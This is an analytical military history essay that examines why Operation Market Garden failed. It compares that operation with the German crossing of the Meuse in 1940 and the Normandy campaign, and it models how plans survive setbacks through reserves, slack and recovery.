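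Another of Brereton's decisions, to allow only one lift a day, did more harm. The transport planes could carry only about half of the three divisions at once. The division commanders wanted the planes to fly more than once on the first day, before the Germans could react. The air commanders answered that their crews needed rest and their planes needed maintenance and repair, and Brereton sided with them. The air commanders had promised to deliver everybody by the third day, but Brereton did not change his mind when later planning showed that it would take four.

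Flying to Arnhem twice on 17 September might have helped less than it seems. The flight took two and a half hours, and fog lay over the English airfields until about nine that morning. Planes that left then, came back and loaded again could not have reached Arnhem again before early evening. Still, the British would have had their second parachute brigade ready to fight on the morning of 18 September, instead of landing it at about three that afternoon.

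The slow build-up left the British at Arnhem with less than half their strength available until the later lifts arrived. They landed two brigades on the first day, but one had to stay and guard the fields where those lifts would come down, so only one could go for the bridge.

### Frost at the bridge

The landing fields were 10 to 13 kilometres from the Arnhem bridge. The division had wanted to land close to the bridge, on both sides of the river. The planners ruled this out because they feared the anti-aircraft guns near the city and thought the ground south of the bridge was too boggy and broken up by dikes. MacDonald doubts that anyone could have said with certainty, then or later, whether the guns and terrain were more dangerous than the distance.

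The capture of the bridge at Grave suggests what a closer landing could do. The 82nd dropped one company south of the Maas and the rest of a regiment north of it, to attack the bridge from both ends. Lieutenant John Thompson's group of 16 men got the jump signal late, saw buildings below, and waited a few more seconds. They landed about 650 metres from the bridge, silenced a gun in a tower beside it and cut every wire they could see. The regiment held the bridge, one of the longest on the route, in less than three hours.

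At Arnhem the parachute brigade needed four hours to assemble and get near the bridge. Two of its three battalions ran into patrols of the 9th SS Panzer Division and stopped for the night west of the city. The third, under Lieutenant Colonel John Frost, slipped past on a small road by the river. One of his companies went to take the railway bridge, which the Germans blew up as the company arrived, and another got into a fight among the outlying houses. At 20:30 Frost took the north end of the road bridge with a single company and his headquarters. Others joined him overnight, but he never had more than about 500 men. He tried twice to take the south end and failed both times.

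On 18 and 19 September the rest of the division tried to reach Frost at the bridge, but German troops now held the streets between them. On the night of 19 September no more than 200 men from four battalions came back from the attempt. Frost's men held on in the houses round the bridge until the afternoon of 20 September, when tanks firing at close range drove them out of the last ones. At dawn on 21 September those who could still walk split into small groups and tried to escape, but none got through.

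Frost held one end of the bridge for nearly three days. Horrocks had planned for his tanks to reach the bridge by midnight on 20 September, a few hours after Frost lost it. Even if they had arrived on time, the Germans would already have held it. The timetable made sense only if most of a division was holding the bridge, and after the first evening the British had no chance of getting a division there.

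### Radios

Major General Roy Urquhart, who commanded the British division, could talk to Frost by radio but not to anyone further away. His sets were too weak to work in woods and streets. On 19 September he could not tell England that the Germans had overrun some of his supply drop zones, and the Germans captured almost all of the food and ammunition dropped that day.

Lieutenant General Frederick Browning, who commanded the airborne corps, had flown in near Nijmegen and knew almost nothing about Arnhem. The first report reached the Americans there on the morning of 18 September, over a telephone line linking Dutch power stations and waterworks. The Dutch resistance had to disguise its messages as technical talk, so it kept them short. The Americans recorded this one as "Dutch Report Germans Winning over British at Arnhem". Later radio fragments were more hopeful, and on 21 September British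 commanders still believed that Frost held the north end of the bridge.

On the first day, an Allied glider came down near the headquarters of General Kurt Student, whose army was facing the British, and someone on board was carrying the Allied orders. Student recalled having them on his desk two hours after the first parachute opened. MacDonald found no American record to confirm the story but saw no reason to doubt it.

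### Thirty-three hours late at Son

XXX Corps fell behind on its first afternoon. Its tanks attacked up the road against five German battalions, two of them SS battalions that the corps' intelligence staff had missed. Horrocks had said informally that he hoped to reach Eindhoven by nightfall. His formal orders went only as far as Valkenswaard, about 10 kilometres short of the city, and the Guards stopped there for the night. They reached Eindhoven at about 19:00 on 18 September.

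By then the Germans had blown up the bridge at Son, north of the city. The 101st had sent one battalion round the village to take the bridge from the side, and two more through the streets. An 88-millimetre gun held up the flanking battalion, while the others, expecting it to have taken the bridge already, spent two hours clearing houses. Both groups were within 50 metres of the bridge when it exploded.

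Major General Maxwell Taylor, who commanded the 101st, had foreseen that he might lose this bridge and had sent a company to capture others near Best, a few kilometres to the west. The company met far more Germans than he expected, and the Germans blew up the road bridge there the next morning.

British engineers, warned in advance, built a temporary bridge at Son overnight. The first tanks crossed at 06:45 on 19 September, at least 33 hours behind schedule by MacDonald's estimate. The column was already nearly a day late when it reached Eindhoven, so the blown bridge accounts for about 12 of those hours. The U.S. Army's account attributes the critical delays to bridges blown along the single road, but fighting along that road caused most of the delay before Son. After crossing, the tanks moved quickly, and the leading cars met the 82nd at Grave at 08:20.

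### Nijmegen

On the afternoon of 19 September, British tanks were in Nijmegen and Frost was still holding out 15 kilometres to the north, but the Germans held the bridge over the Waal. Historians and veterans have argued about this bridge more than any other except Arnhem's, because the Americans had a chance to take it on the first day.

Brigadier General James Gavin, who commanded the 82nd, had too few troops for all his objectives. South-east of Nijmegen lies a wooded ridge 13 kilometres long, and behind it, across the German border, is the Reichswald forest. Gavin thought that if the Germans came out of the forest and took the ridge, they would control all his bridges. Browning agreed. In his written order he called holding the ridge "imperative", and Gavin remembered him forbidding any attempt on the Nijmegen bridge until the division had secured everything else. Browning's recollection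 in 1955 was slightly different. He said he had wanted every effort made to take the bridge as soon as possible, but had considered the ridge essential.

About two days before take-off, Gavin decided to risk one battalion on the bridge. He recalled telling Colonel Roy Lindquist to send it "without delay after landing". Lindquist recalled that none of his men were to go until his regiment had secured its part of the ridge and a landing field. Both accounts date from after the war, and the interviews that army historians held with Lindquist's regiment are missing from the files. Nobody can now establish which man was right, but Bungay's account of friction fits the case well enough, since two competent officers came away from one conversation with different understandings of the orders.

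The battalion dug in on the edge of Nijmegen and met almost no Germans. At about 18:30 it sent a patrol to look at the bridge. Dutch civilians said 18 men were guarding it. The patrol's radio failed, and nobody heard from it until morning. When Gavin learned that the battalion had not moved, he ordered it to go at once. One of its two companies got lost in the dark. The other reached a traffic circle near the centre at about 22:00, just as SS troops were getting out of their trucks on the far side. Field Marshal Walter Model, the German commander, had sent them from Arnhem that afternoon or evening, and they had apparently crossed the Arnhem bridge before Frost reached it.

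One company tried again on the morning of 18 September and got within a block of the defences before withdrawing. That afternoon Gavin proposed a night attack with up to two battalions. Browning approved it, then changed his mind because the ridge seemed more important and XXX Corps was still south of Eindhoven.

The threat from the Reichswald was partly imaginary. Before the drop, intelligence officers led the 82nd to believe that German tanks were gathering in the forest, and a rumour put their number at 1,000. A patrol found none there on the first evening. But German battalions did come out of the forest on 18 September and overrun the fields where Gavin's gliders were about to land, and the Americans cleared the fields only just in time. On 20 September a stronger attack reached Mook, close to the Heumen bridge that XXX Corps was using. Gavin and Browning were right to guard the ridge,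 but holding it did not require Lindquist's battalion to stay in the quiet suburb where it spent the first afternoon.

When the Guards arrived, Gavin and Horrocks agreed to attack the bridge from both ends. The paratroopers had found no boats, so the British had to bring some up the crowded road. Gavin expected 33 by the next morning, but only 26 came, made of canvas and plywood, and they arrived 20 minutes before the attack. At 15:00 on 20 September an American battalion paddled them across 400 metres of fast water, in daylight, under machine-gun fire. Half the boats reached the other side. The battalion lost 107 men killed, wounded or missing that afternoon. At 19:10 British tanks crossed the road bridge and met the Americans at the northern end.

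The tanks then stopped, and the British did not renew the advance until late on 21 September, a delay many Americans could not understand. The British had only the Guards Armoured Division at Nijmegen, and part of it was standing in for the 82nd's glider infantry, which fog had kept in England. Germans were still shooting from the girders of the bridge. The infantry division that was supposed to lead the next stage took three days to cover about 100 kilometres of jammed road.

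These difficulties were real, but a dash on the evening of 20 September could hardly have met a stronger defence than the Guards found the next day. By then the Germans had put two battalions, 11 tanks and a row of heavy guns across the road about five kilometres north of Nijmegen, and the Guards' tanks could not leave the road to get round them. A dash that evening might have reached the river, but it would not have saved Frost, whose men had already lost their last buildings, and the tanks would have had to fight for the Arnhem bridge from the south bank.

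Taking the Nijmegen bridge on the first afternoon seems more likely to have got the tanks to Arnhem than any other single change to how the plan was carried out. If the Americans had done so, the Guards could have driven straight over it on 19 September, when Frost could still hold out for another day and the Germans had fewer guns on the road to Arnhem.

### Weather and the road

The weather was perfect on 17 September but rarely good over the next five days. On 19 September glider pilots flew through mist so thick that they could see only a metre of their tow ropes. Only 36 of the 101st's 66 guns arrived. The Polish brigade, due that day, could not take off until 21 September, and then only 53 of its 110 planes dropped their men. The 82nd's glider infantry arrived on 23 September, four days late.

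The flanking corps could not keep up. One had only a single division at first, both had to cross marshy ground, and Montgomery later called their progress "depressingly slow". Their delay left long stretches of the road with few defenders. On 22 September the Germans cut the road north of Veghel and held it for a day. On 24 September they cut it again a few kilometres to the south and kept it closed until 26 September.

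Urquhart's men had withdrawn into a pocket by the river at Oosterbeek, west of Arnhem. The Poles had landed on the opposite bank, but the Germans had just captured the ferry, and only about 200 Poles got across in small boats and on rafts. On the night of 25 September the survivors wrapped their boots in rags and crossed back in the rain. About 9,000 men had fought north of the river, and 2,398 returned. American Heritage's *Hell's Highway To Arnhem* (2025) puts the losses of the two American divisions at about 3,500.

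### What the planners knew

Everyone involved could have worked out two of the causes beforehand with arithmetic. Brereton knew how many planes he had, and the planners recognised that losing any bridge could cause serious delay or even defeat. Horrocks spoke confidently at his briefing, but he privately asked an American liaison officer how many days' rations the airborne troops would carry, and "How long can they hold out?"

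Although the mist of 19 September could not have been forecast a week earlier, anyone could have guessed that the Allies couldn't count on three or four good flying days in a row in north-western Europe in autumn. The plan Montgomery's staff made could survive one day of bad weather only if the Allies captured the bridges quickly.

The role of the German tanks is harder to judge. On 3 September, a week before Montgomery proposed the operation, Model ordered the 9th and 10th SS Panzer Divisions to the Arnhem area to rest and refit. He chose the area without anticipating the attack. A Dutch Parliament inquiry later heard a claim that a traitor had given the plan away, but the man who made it could not support it under oath. On 9 September, Model ordered the 10th to continue into Germany and the 9th to prepare to move to Aachen. Only small parts of either division had left by 17 September. If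 the Allies had waited another week, both divisions might have been gone, or the Allies might have faced something worse.

The Allies heard about these divisions before the landing. By 10 September British intelligence had passed on reports from the Dutch resistance that battered armoured units were refitting around Eindhoven and Nijmegen. A few days later Eisenhower's intelligence staff named the 9th SS Panzer Division and probably the 10th. Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, was worried enough to visit Montgomery. He wanted either the equivalent of a second division dropped at Arnhem or one of the American divisions moved there. After the war he said that Montgomery "ridiculed the idea". Smith, who worked for a rival headquarters, is the only source for this exchange, but the plan did not change.

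So Piper (1997), in *Intelligence Planning for Airborne Operations*, a U.S. Army study, has good grounds for treating the intelligence failure of Market Garden as a myth. The intelligence staffs had found the divisions, but they were less reliable on exactly where the tanks were and what they could do. Their reports pointed to Eindhoven, Nijmegen and the town of Kleve across the border, which helped focus Gavin's attention on the Reichswald. They also missed the SS battalions on XXX Corps' road.

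The planners' larger mistake was to underestimate how quickly the German army could recover. Four days before the landing, the British airborne corps thought that the Germans in the Netherlands had few infantry reserves and between 50 and 100 tanks, and that they could not gather enough troops to stop the advance once the front line broke. The two SS divisions were weak, each with about the strength of a reinforced regiment. But weak units were enough to stop the advance, because Model and his generals quickly assembled them from whatever troops were at hand, including stragglers from the retreat, sailors, airmen from training schools and battalions of men with stomach complaints. Before the drop, the 82nd's intelligence officer had learned from a captured document that the Germans were regrouping their beaten units with a control he called "little short of remarkable".

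MacDonald thinks the Allied estimate would have been about right two weeks earlier. The Germans had almost nothing on the Dutch border until Student arrived on 4 September. Montgomery understood that delay helped the Germans, and brought the attack forward from 23 September or later to 17 September, which left a week to plan it. He probably had to hurry, but the haste left little time to fix the faults in the air plan, and the opportunity was already shrinking.

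The Germans also had bad luck and made mistakes. Their commanders expected landings almost anywhere except the southern Netherlands. Model had his headquarters in a hotel about three kilometres from the British landing fields and fled when the gliders came down. He forbade his troops to destroy the Nijmegen bridge because he wanted it for a counterattack, and relented only after the Allies had taken it. If he had blown it up on 18 September, the operation would probably have ended there.

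### Was the concept sound?

Montgomery called the operation 90 per cent successful, and in his 1958 memoirs he wrote that he remained its "unrepentant advocate". He argued that it would have succeeded despite his own mistakes, the weather and the SS divisions if Eisenhower had backed it fully from the start with aircraft, troops and supplies.

The 90 per cent figure is fair as a count of kilometres or bridges, but the Allies took the other bridges in order to reach the one at Arnhem. They did gain a corridor about 100 kilometres long and crossings over the Maas and the Waal, and they used the Maas crossing for an offensive in February 1945.

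Montgomery's complaint about supplies is partly justified. The corps on his flanks were short of them, and stronger attacks on either side would have made the road harder to cut. But he had made the same complaint to Eisenhower on 11 September, and after Eisenhower promised him 1,000 tons a day by air and truck, Montgomery wrote that he was "most grateful". He did not ask for more troops at Arnhem when Smith urged him to. More supplies also would not have given him a second road, or enough planes to carry three divisions at once.

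Others have defended the idea more cautiously. General Omar Bradley, who had not wanted to give up the transport planes that brought his supplies, later called the operation one of the most imaginative of the war, according to the U.S. Army. A military historian writing for HistoryNet was at first a fierce critic, influenced by the British historian Ronald Lewin, who wrote that courage at Arnhem had "lacked the bodyguard of competent planning". After years of studying campaigns and walking the ground, the HistoryNet historian came to find some of the usual criticisms glib, though he still counts many errors. *Operation Market Garden* (Watts, 2012) focuses instead on rivalry between the Allies and the ambition of their commanders. Ambition may explain why Montgomery pressed for a thrust in his own sector, but it does not show whether the thrust could have worked.

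Some officers at the time doubted the choice of Arnhem more than the idea of the operation. Arnhem lay further from the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, than the crossings upstream, and going there meant crossing one more big river. Miles Dempsey, who commanded the British Second Army, reportedly wanted the drop to be near Wesel instead, closer to the Americans on his right. Montgomery answered such objections by saying that the Germans would least expect an attack through Arnhem, that it would go round the northern end of their border defences, and that planes could reach it from England. He was right about the surprise, as on 14 September Model's intelligence officer predicted a British attack towards the Ruhr with landings well east of the Rhine.

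The plan required capturing so many bridges in turn that it was likely to fail somewhere, even if each capture was likely to succeed. It still came close, and if the Americans had taken the Nijmegen bridge on the first day, the Guards would have had a fair chance of reaching Frost. The plan could have worked, but only with ordinary luck at nearly every crossing. Whether it would have led to victory in 1944 is much more doubtful. XXX Corps would have needed fuel and ammunition for a drive into Germany while holding a Rhine bridgehead at the end of one road, which the Germans cut twice in a week.

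### Antwerp

Those supplies would have had to come through a port. The British had captured Antwerp, one of Europe's largest ports, at the start of September. But it lies well inland, and the Allies could not use it until they drove the Germans from both banks of the Scheldt estuary, which ships had to pass through.

General Hans Reinhard, whose corps was defending the area, expected the British to push north from Antwerp. A short advance would have cut the narrow strip of land joining the islands and peninsulas of the Scheldt estuary to the rest of the Netherlands, trapping the German Fifteenth Army on the coast to the west. Reinhard had only one division to stop the British. But Montgomery wanted to reach the Rhine and sent his army north-east, towards Eindhoven. General Gustav von Zangen, who commanded the Fifteenth Army, ferried most of it across the estuary behind the British.

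Some of these troops ended up in the path of Market Garden. The 59th Infantry Division had crossed the estuary and was getting off its trains at Tilburg, west of the corridor, when the airborne landings began. Student sent it to Best, where it stopped the 101st from capturing a bridge to replace the one at Son, and parts of it later helped to cut the road. The division was short of ammunition because it had left most of its stock across the estuary. Had the British closed the exit in the first week of September, the division would not have been in the way.

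Eisenhower had thought that Market Garden would at least help Montgomery to clear the estuary afterwards. The case for going to Arnhem first was that the Germans were beaten only for the moment, so the chance to cross the Rhine against a disorganised enemy would soon pass, while the port could wait until October. American Heritage quotes Chester Wilmot, an Australian war correspondent turned historian, who saw the operation as the "last, slender chance" of ending the war in 1944. The argument is reasonable, but it depended on the German army collapsing once the Allies were over the river, because only then could the Allies do without the port. If the Germans had fought on, an Allied army beyond the Rhine would soon have been short of supplies.

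By 17 September the Germans were clearly not collapsing on the Dutch border. In his memoirs Montgomery defended Market Garden but conceded that he had made a bad mistake in supposing the Canadians could open the approaches to Antwerp while he went for the Ruhr. The fighting for the Scheldt estuary lasted until early November, and the first convoy docked at Antwerp on 28 November.

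## Why do some campaigns succeed after their plans break down?

At Arnhem the Allies ran out of time. Three months earlier, many of the same commanders had landed in Normandy, missed important objectives on the first day, fallen weeks behind schedule and still driven the Germans out of most of France. The German generals who failed in Russia had beaten France in 1940, although much went wrong in that attack too. These campaigns differed partly in how much the attackers could do after a step failed, and some arithmetic shows how large that difference can be.

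### The arithmetic of repair

If a plan needs n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. With ten steps at 90% each, that is about 35%.

This calculation assumes that one failure ruins the plan. Now let r be the chance that the army notices a failed step and puts it right in time. A step can succeed at the first attempt, with probability p, or it can fail and somebody can repair it, with probability (1 − p) × r. So:

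chance that one step succeeds = p + (1 − p) × r

chance that the plan succeeds = [p + (1 − p) × r]ⁿ

The table shows the results when p is 90%.

| Chance of repairing a failed step (r) | Chance that one step succeeds | Ten-step plan | Twenty-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 82% | 67% |

An army that gets each step right 90% of the time and repairs half its failures does as well as one that repairs nothing but gets each step right 95% of the time. In this model, better preparation and better recovery are interchangeable. In practice they differ, because a staff can improve a step beforehand only if it knows which step is weak, whereas a commander can send a spare battalion or more boats to whichever step has failed.

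### Deadlines and shared causes

The formula treats each repair as if it had its own supply of time. In a chain of river crossings, all the repairs use up the same hours. Imagine eight crossings leading to a small force that holds the last bridge. Each crossing has a 90% chance of going well, and engineers need half a day to replace a bridge that the enemy has blown up. If the force at the far end can survive only one such delay, the plan works when no more than one crossing fails:

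0.9⁸ + 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 81%

The chance would be 43% with no time to spare and 96% with time for two repairs. The first half day of slack raises it far more than the second. The Allied tanks heading for Arnhem had already lost more than a day when they found the Nijmegen bridge still in German hands.

The steps of a real plan are rarely independent, because one cause can make several of them fail together. Suppose each crossing has a 97% chance of success if the defenders are weak, which is true in four cases out of five, and a 62% chance if they are strong. A single crossing still has a 90% chance on average, but the chance that every crossing succeeds is higher than it would be if the crossings were independent.

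| Failed crossings the army has time to repair | Failures independent | Failures with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 63% |
| 1 | 81% | 81% |
| 2 | 96% | 87% |

A shared cause of failure helps a plan with no slack, because it also makes the steps more likely to succeed together. But it makes extra slack less useful. When the defenders are strong, an army with time for two repairs still fails almost two times in three.

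A single cause can also disrupt both a plan and the efforts to repair it. Fog that keeps one wave of transport planes on the ground also delays the planes bringing replacements, and a traffic jam that delays the infantry also delays the trucks carrying the bridges. A planner who wants to recover from bad weather therefore needs reserves that do not depend on the weather.

### The Meuse, May 1940

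Germany attacked the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France on 10 May 1940, and France asked for an armistice within six weeks. In *Trying Not to Lose It*, a study of Allied planning, Shuster (2023) finds that the two sides were roughly equal in strength except in the air, where Germany had the larger force.

Maurice Gamelin, the Allied supreme commander, expected the main German attack in central Belgium and planned to meet it there with his most mobile troops. The German staff had originally planned that attack, but Hitler thought it too predictable. He preferred General Erich von Manstein's idea, which Halder turned into the final version of Fall Gelb (Case Yellow). One army group would attack in the north and draw the Allies forward. Another, with most of the tanks, would come through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, cross the river Meuse around Sedan and drive to the Channel behind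 the Allied troops.

This plan required about 41,000 vehicles to pass through the Ardennes on four roads, and by 13 May the jam behind the leading divisions stretched back some 250 kilometres. Allied bombers might have severely damaged the stalled columns. French airmen reported them, but their commanders continued to treat Belgium as the main front.

In February Halder had doubted that the army could attack across the Meuse before the ninth day. Heinz Guderian, who commanded the three panzer divisions at Sedan, attacked on the fourth, with much of his artillery still stuck on the roads. He recalled that his staff had no time to write new orders, so they reused a set from a recent war game and changed the dates and times.

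Aircraft had to replace the missing guns. Guderian had agreed with the air force on hours of continuous small attacks, which would keep the French gunners under cover while his men crossed. His superior, Ewald von Kleist, arranged a single massive raid instead. The new order reached the air units too late, which helped the attackers because the units flew the attacks Guderian had wanted.

Only one of the three divisions crossed easily on the afternoon of 13 May. Another arrived late and made little progress until the neighbouring division cleared the bunkers facing it. The third lost most of its rubber boats to French fire, but an engineer sergeant, Walter Rubarth, got across with a handful of men and knocked out several bunkers.

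The Germans could survive these setbacks at Sedan because their divisions were crossing side by side, and one successful crossing was enough for the others to exploit. On the road to Arnhem, the Allies had to cross every river in turn. If three independent attempts each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, while the chance that all three work is about 13%.

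The next night was still dangerous, because the corps had only one bridge that could take tanks, and engineers didn't finish it until around midnight. The French had planned a counterattack with infantry and light tanks, but a rumour that German tanks were already over the river set off a panic among their artillery. The counterattack didn't start until the morning of 14 May. By then German tanks had in fact crossed, and they defeated it. Allied bombers attacked the bridges that day but failed to destroy them, and the British lost about 40 of the 71 bombers they sent.

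Guderian then took another risk by turning two divisions west, leaving the third and an infantry regiment to protect the crossing. His superiors twice ordered him to stop because they feared a French attack on his long open flank, but both times he argued and was allowed to continue. His tanks reached the Channel on 20 May. Four days later Hitler and the army group commander halted the panzers outside Dunkirk, and the Allies evacuated about 338,000 men by sea, so the Germans never completed the encirclement they had planned.

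*The Blitzkrieg Legend* (Frieser 2013), first published in 1995 as the official German history of the campaign, concludes that both sides had sound plans and that execution decided the outcome, including the execution of plans that officers improvised. Shuster instead thinks Gamelin had set his armies up to fail before the fighting began, because he planned against one German course of action and ignored more dangerous ones.

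Gamelin's use of the French Seventh Army is Shuster's best evidence. Under his first plan, much of this army stayed in reserve near Reims, about 80 kilometres from Sedan. In November 1939 he assigned it to the line in northern Belgium, and in March 1940 he extended its task as far as Breda, in the Netherlands. HistoryNet's review of *The Blitzkrieg Legend* calls the Allied advances to Breda and the river Dyle brilliant manoeuvres "for the wrong side". Churchill wrote in his memoirs that he asked Gamelin on 16 May where the strategic reserve was, and Gamelin answered that there was none.

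Shuster goes too far in calling the Allied position hopeless from the start. In his book on the campaign, reviewed in the New York Journal of Books, Lloyd Clark finds several occasions when better-organised French tanks could have disrupted or even stopped the advance. But their explanations are compatible. The slow counterattack at Sedan was a failure of execution, and the French could not recover from it because Gamelin had sent his reserve to the far end of the front.

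The improvisation also makes it hard to credit the result to the planners alone. Richardson, in *Fall Gelb & the German Blitzkrieg of 1940*, a U.S. Army study, denies that the campaign was a breakthrough in operational planning. Manstein and Halder put the tanks in the right place, but the result also depended heavily on Guderian's speed and the French commanders' slowness.

### Normandy, June to September 1944

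On 15 May 1944 Montgomery, who was to command the landing forces, briefed the Allied leaders in London using a large map with lines showing where the armies should be by given dates. *Jazz and the Orchestra*, an article by FitzGerald, a former British soldier, compares the lines to a broken clock, because they were right on D-Day, the day of the landing, and again at about D+90, ninety days later.

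The landings went wrong from the first hour. At Utah, one of the two American beaches, the current carried the first boats nearly two kilometres south of their target. Brigadier General Theodore Roosevelt Jr., who landed with them, found the area lightly defended and had the later waves land there too. At Omaha, the other American beach, the bombers had missed the defences, and 27 of the 29 amphibious tanks that one battalion launched at sea sank on the way in. German guns covered the valleys that the troops were supposed to use to leave the beach, so small groups climbed the bluffs between the valleys while destroyers came in close to fire at the gun positions.

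By nightfall on D-Day the Allies were ashore on all five beaches but had not taken Caen, which Montgomery had hoped to capture that day. They took it 33 days later. They took Cherbourg, their first large port, 20 days after the landings, but the Germans had wrecked its harbour and ships could not use it for some weeks.

Until then the Allies had to land nearly everything over the beaches and through two artificial harbours towed across the Channel in pieces. The supply history from the U.S. Army's Office of the Chief of Military History dates the "Great Storm" to 19–22 June. The storm wrecked the American harbour and drove about 800 vessels ashore. Engineers used parts of the American harbour to repair the British one.

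The armies stayed supplied largely because of a method that planners had rejected. On D+1 unloading was so far behind that crews began "drying out" ships, running them onto the beach and unloading them over the sand once the tide went out. Eisenhower wrote in his report on the campaign, reproduced by the Sons of Liberty Museum, that this had been thought too dangerous to try but worked so well that it became routine. Its one drawback was that ships took longer to turn round. The Allies landed more than 500,000 men by D+9 and the millionth on D+28. By D+38 they had landed a million tons of stores and nearly 300,000 vehicles.

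The front hardly moved for weeks. In the west the Americans fought from field to field through thick hedgerows on earth banks, and tanks exposed their thin undersides when they climbed over. Sergeant Curtis Culin helped develop steel teeth that let a tank push straight through. Workshops cut the teeth from German beach obstacles and fitted them to about three in five of the tanks in the next big attack. Around Caen the British and Canadians advanced slowly, but they faced most of the German armour.

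On 25 July the Americans attacked near Saint-Lô after a huge air bombardment and broke through within days. Hitler ordered his tanks to counterattack westwards at Mortain, deeper into the encirclement forming around them. FitzGerald cites this as a move nobody would have predicted, since the sound military choice was to keep an escape route open to the east. The Germans lost most of an army's equipment in the pocket near Falaise.

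The planners had expected the Germans to make a stand on the river Seine. The Allies would reach it 90 days after D-Day, then stop to build up supplies. The Allies actually reached it somewhat early, found a beaten enemy and kept going. In the 19 days from 25 August to 12 September, they crossed ground that the planners had allowed about 260 days for.

The supply forecasts were therefore wrong in both directions. Planners had doubted that they could support even 12 American divisions beyond the Seine before D+120, but at D+90 they were supplying 16 about 240 kilometres beyond the river. They did this by running trucks day and night and leaving other units without transport.

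Williams is more critical in *A Marine Corps Logistician Examines Logistics Planning and Execution During Operation OVERLORD*. He argues that the American attack reached its culminating point at the German frontier because of unclear command relationships, poor supply planning and the decision not to seize key ports in Brittany. The Americans had planned to use those ports, but once the German front broke, they sent most of General Patton's army east in pursuit. They took Brest on 19 September, but the port was too badly damaged to use.

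Williams is right that the decision hurt the Allies in the autumn. But the ports were meant to support a slow advance against an army that still held together. By August the Germans were in flight, and sending Patton west would have given them weeks to recover. The Allies instead used up their spare supplies to exploit a victory they had not planned for.

### How the winners recovered

In 1940 the Germans had few spare resources and very little time, but they recovered and won because they acted faster than the French could react. The Allies in 1944 were slow and often clumsy, but they had enough spare resources and time to recover anyway.

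| What helped | Germans on the Meuse, 1940 | Allies in Normandy, 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | Infantry divisions, still marching up behind the tanks | Fresh divisions landing every week |
| Spare capacity | Little: one tank bridge at Sedan on the first night | Beaches that could take more than planners had thought |
| Local initiative | Officers who changed or evaded orders | Soldiers who found new ways off the beach and through the hedgerows |
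| Time | Days, until French reserves could arrive | Weeks, because the Germans could not mass a strong counterattack |
| The enemy | Slow to recognise the main attack | Divided in command and waiting for a second landing |

The German response to the Normandy landings shows how much a slow enemy can help an attacker. *Behind Enemy Plans* (Podliska, Hecox and Sagun, 2021) reconstructs what each German commander was supposed to do if the Allies landed, and checks whether he did it. Rommel wanted the tanks close to the beaches. His superior, Gerd von Rundstedt, wanted them further back, out of range of naval guns. The high command gave Rommel three panzer divisions and put the rest elsewhere. Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, planned to send his home-defence fighters to France on a coded signal. He thought the reports of 5 June described a feint and did not issue the signal until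 7 June.

Podliska and colleagues put the most blame on Hugo Sperrle, who commanded the air fleet in France, and Theodor Krancke, the naval commander. They clear Hitler, who had foreseen an attack in the west and, by April, an attack on Normandy. This seems generous, because Rundstedt ordered two reserve panzer divisions forward early on 6 June and Hitler's headquarters held them back until the afternoon.

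Their method identifies people who did not do their part, but it doesn't show whether doing it would have changed the result. Sperrle had 319 operational aircraft, and the Allies had more than 10,000. German mistakes gave the Allies time to fix their own, but if Sperrle had acted promptly, he would probably have lost his aircraft sooner. An attacker with a large enough margin can recover even against an enemy who makes few mistakes, but the Germans at Sedan had no such margin.

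### What the elder Moltke planned in advance

The elder Moltke wrote in his 1871 essay on strategy that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty "beyond the first contact with the main hostile force", according to WIST, a collection of quotations. He explained that victory or defeat in a battle changes the situation so much that nobody can see past it. The well-known saying attributed to him, that no plan survives contact with the enemy, is broader than what he wrote.

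In *The Franco-German War of 1870-71*, which he finished in January 1888, Moltke called it a delusion to think that anyone can plan a campaign far ahead and carry it out exactly. He wrote that the first collision with the enemy makes some intended steps impossible and makes others possible that had seemed out of reach. The most a commander can do is judge the circumstances correctly, decide what is best for the moment and carry it through.

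Yet the same book shows how much he did plan. His staff had worked out train and march tables for each body of troops that gave the day and hour of departure, the length of the journey and even the refreshment stops. When war came, the king only had to sign the order. Fourteen days after mobilisation began, 300,000 men were on and beyond the Rhine.

Moltke planned in detail only up to the advance to the frontier, while the enemy could not yet disrupt his plans. For the rest of the campaign he set a few lasting aims. The army would head for Paris, push the French north, away from the rich southern provinces, and attack them wherever it found them, staying compact enough to outnumber them. He left other decisions to be made on the spot. Another 100,000 men could not travel for three weeks because the railways were full, so he had to begin the war with a reserve.

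The French in 1870 also improvised, and it went badly. They meant to strike first across the Rhine, but the railways could take only 100,000 men to Strasbourg, and another 150,000 had to stop at Metz. Reservists sat in depots whose staff did not know where their regiments were. Staff officers had maps of Germany but none of France. The ministry in Paris finally left the troops to manage on their own, in the hope that "on se débrouillera" (people will muddle through). Moltke's officers could adapt because they had arrived with their men, guns and wagons, while the French had to improvise just to find theirs.

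Moltke's account needs some caution because he was describing his own success. His nephew, the younger Moltke, wrote the book's preface and conceded that his uncle had arranged the results to agree with the plan of campaign. The elder Moltke had also told him that military history is always "dressed for effect", and that patriotism forbids damaging the prestige of the army's great men. But he expressed the same view of planning outside the book, in a letter of January 1890 to Spenser Wilkinson, a British writer on military affairs, who printed it in *The Brain of an Army*. In it he wrote that a plan changes after the first great collision, and that success or failure in battle leads to operations nobody had intended.

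Terence Holmes, who compared the forces of Schlieffen and the younger Moltke, argues in *Planning versus Chaos in Clausewitz's On War* that commentators have made too much of chaos in Clausewitz. On his reading, Clausewitz thought that a planner should predict the enemy's responses and build them into the plan, and did not think they were bound to wreck it.

The elder Moltke also did some of this. He expected the French to threaten southern Germany through the Black Forest, and agreed beforehand with the southern states that attacking into Alsace from further north would protect them best. So he and Clausewitz, as Holmes reads him, disagree mainly about how far ahead it is worth trying to predict.

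FitzGerald thinks modern staffs have forgotten this limit on planning. He describes British orders hundreds of pages long, with coloured charts that set out what each unit, and even the enemy, will do at each hour. He has watched commanders wait for their slot on the chart even though they could see the enemy doing something else. He would rather they improvised like a jazz band than followed a score like an orchestra, and he suggests drawing everything after the start of an attack in dashed lines. One reader replied that an army never has enough guns and aircraft for everyone at once, so somebody must decide beforehand who gets them and when. Both points hold for Normandy, where staffs had to schedule thousands of ships, but the soldiers at Omaha had to abandon the schedule to get off the beach.

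### The campaigns missing from the list

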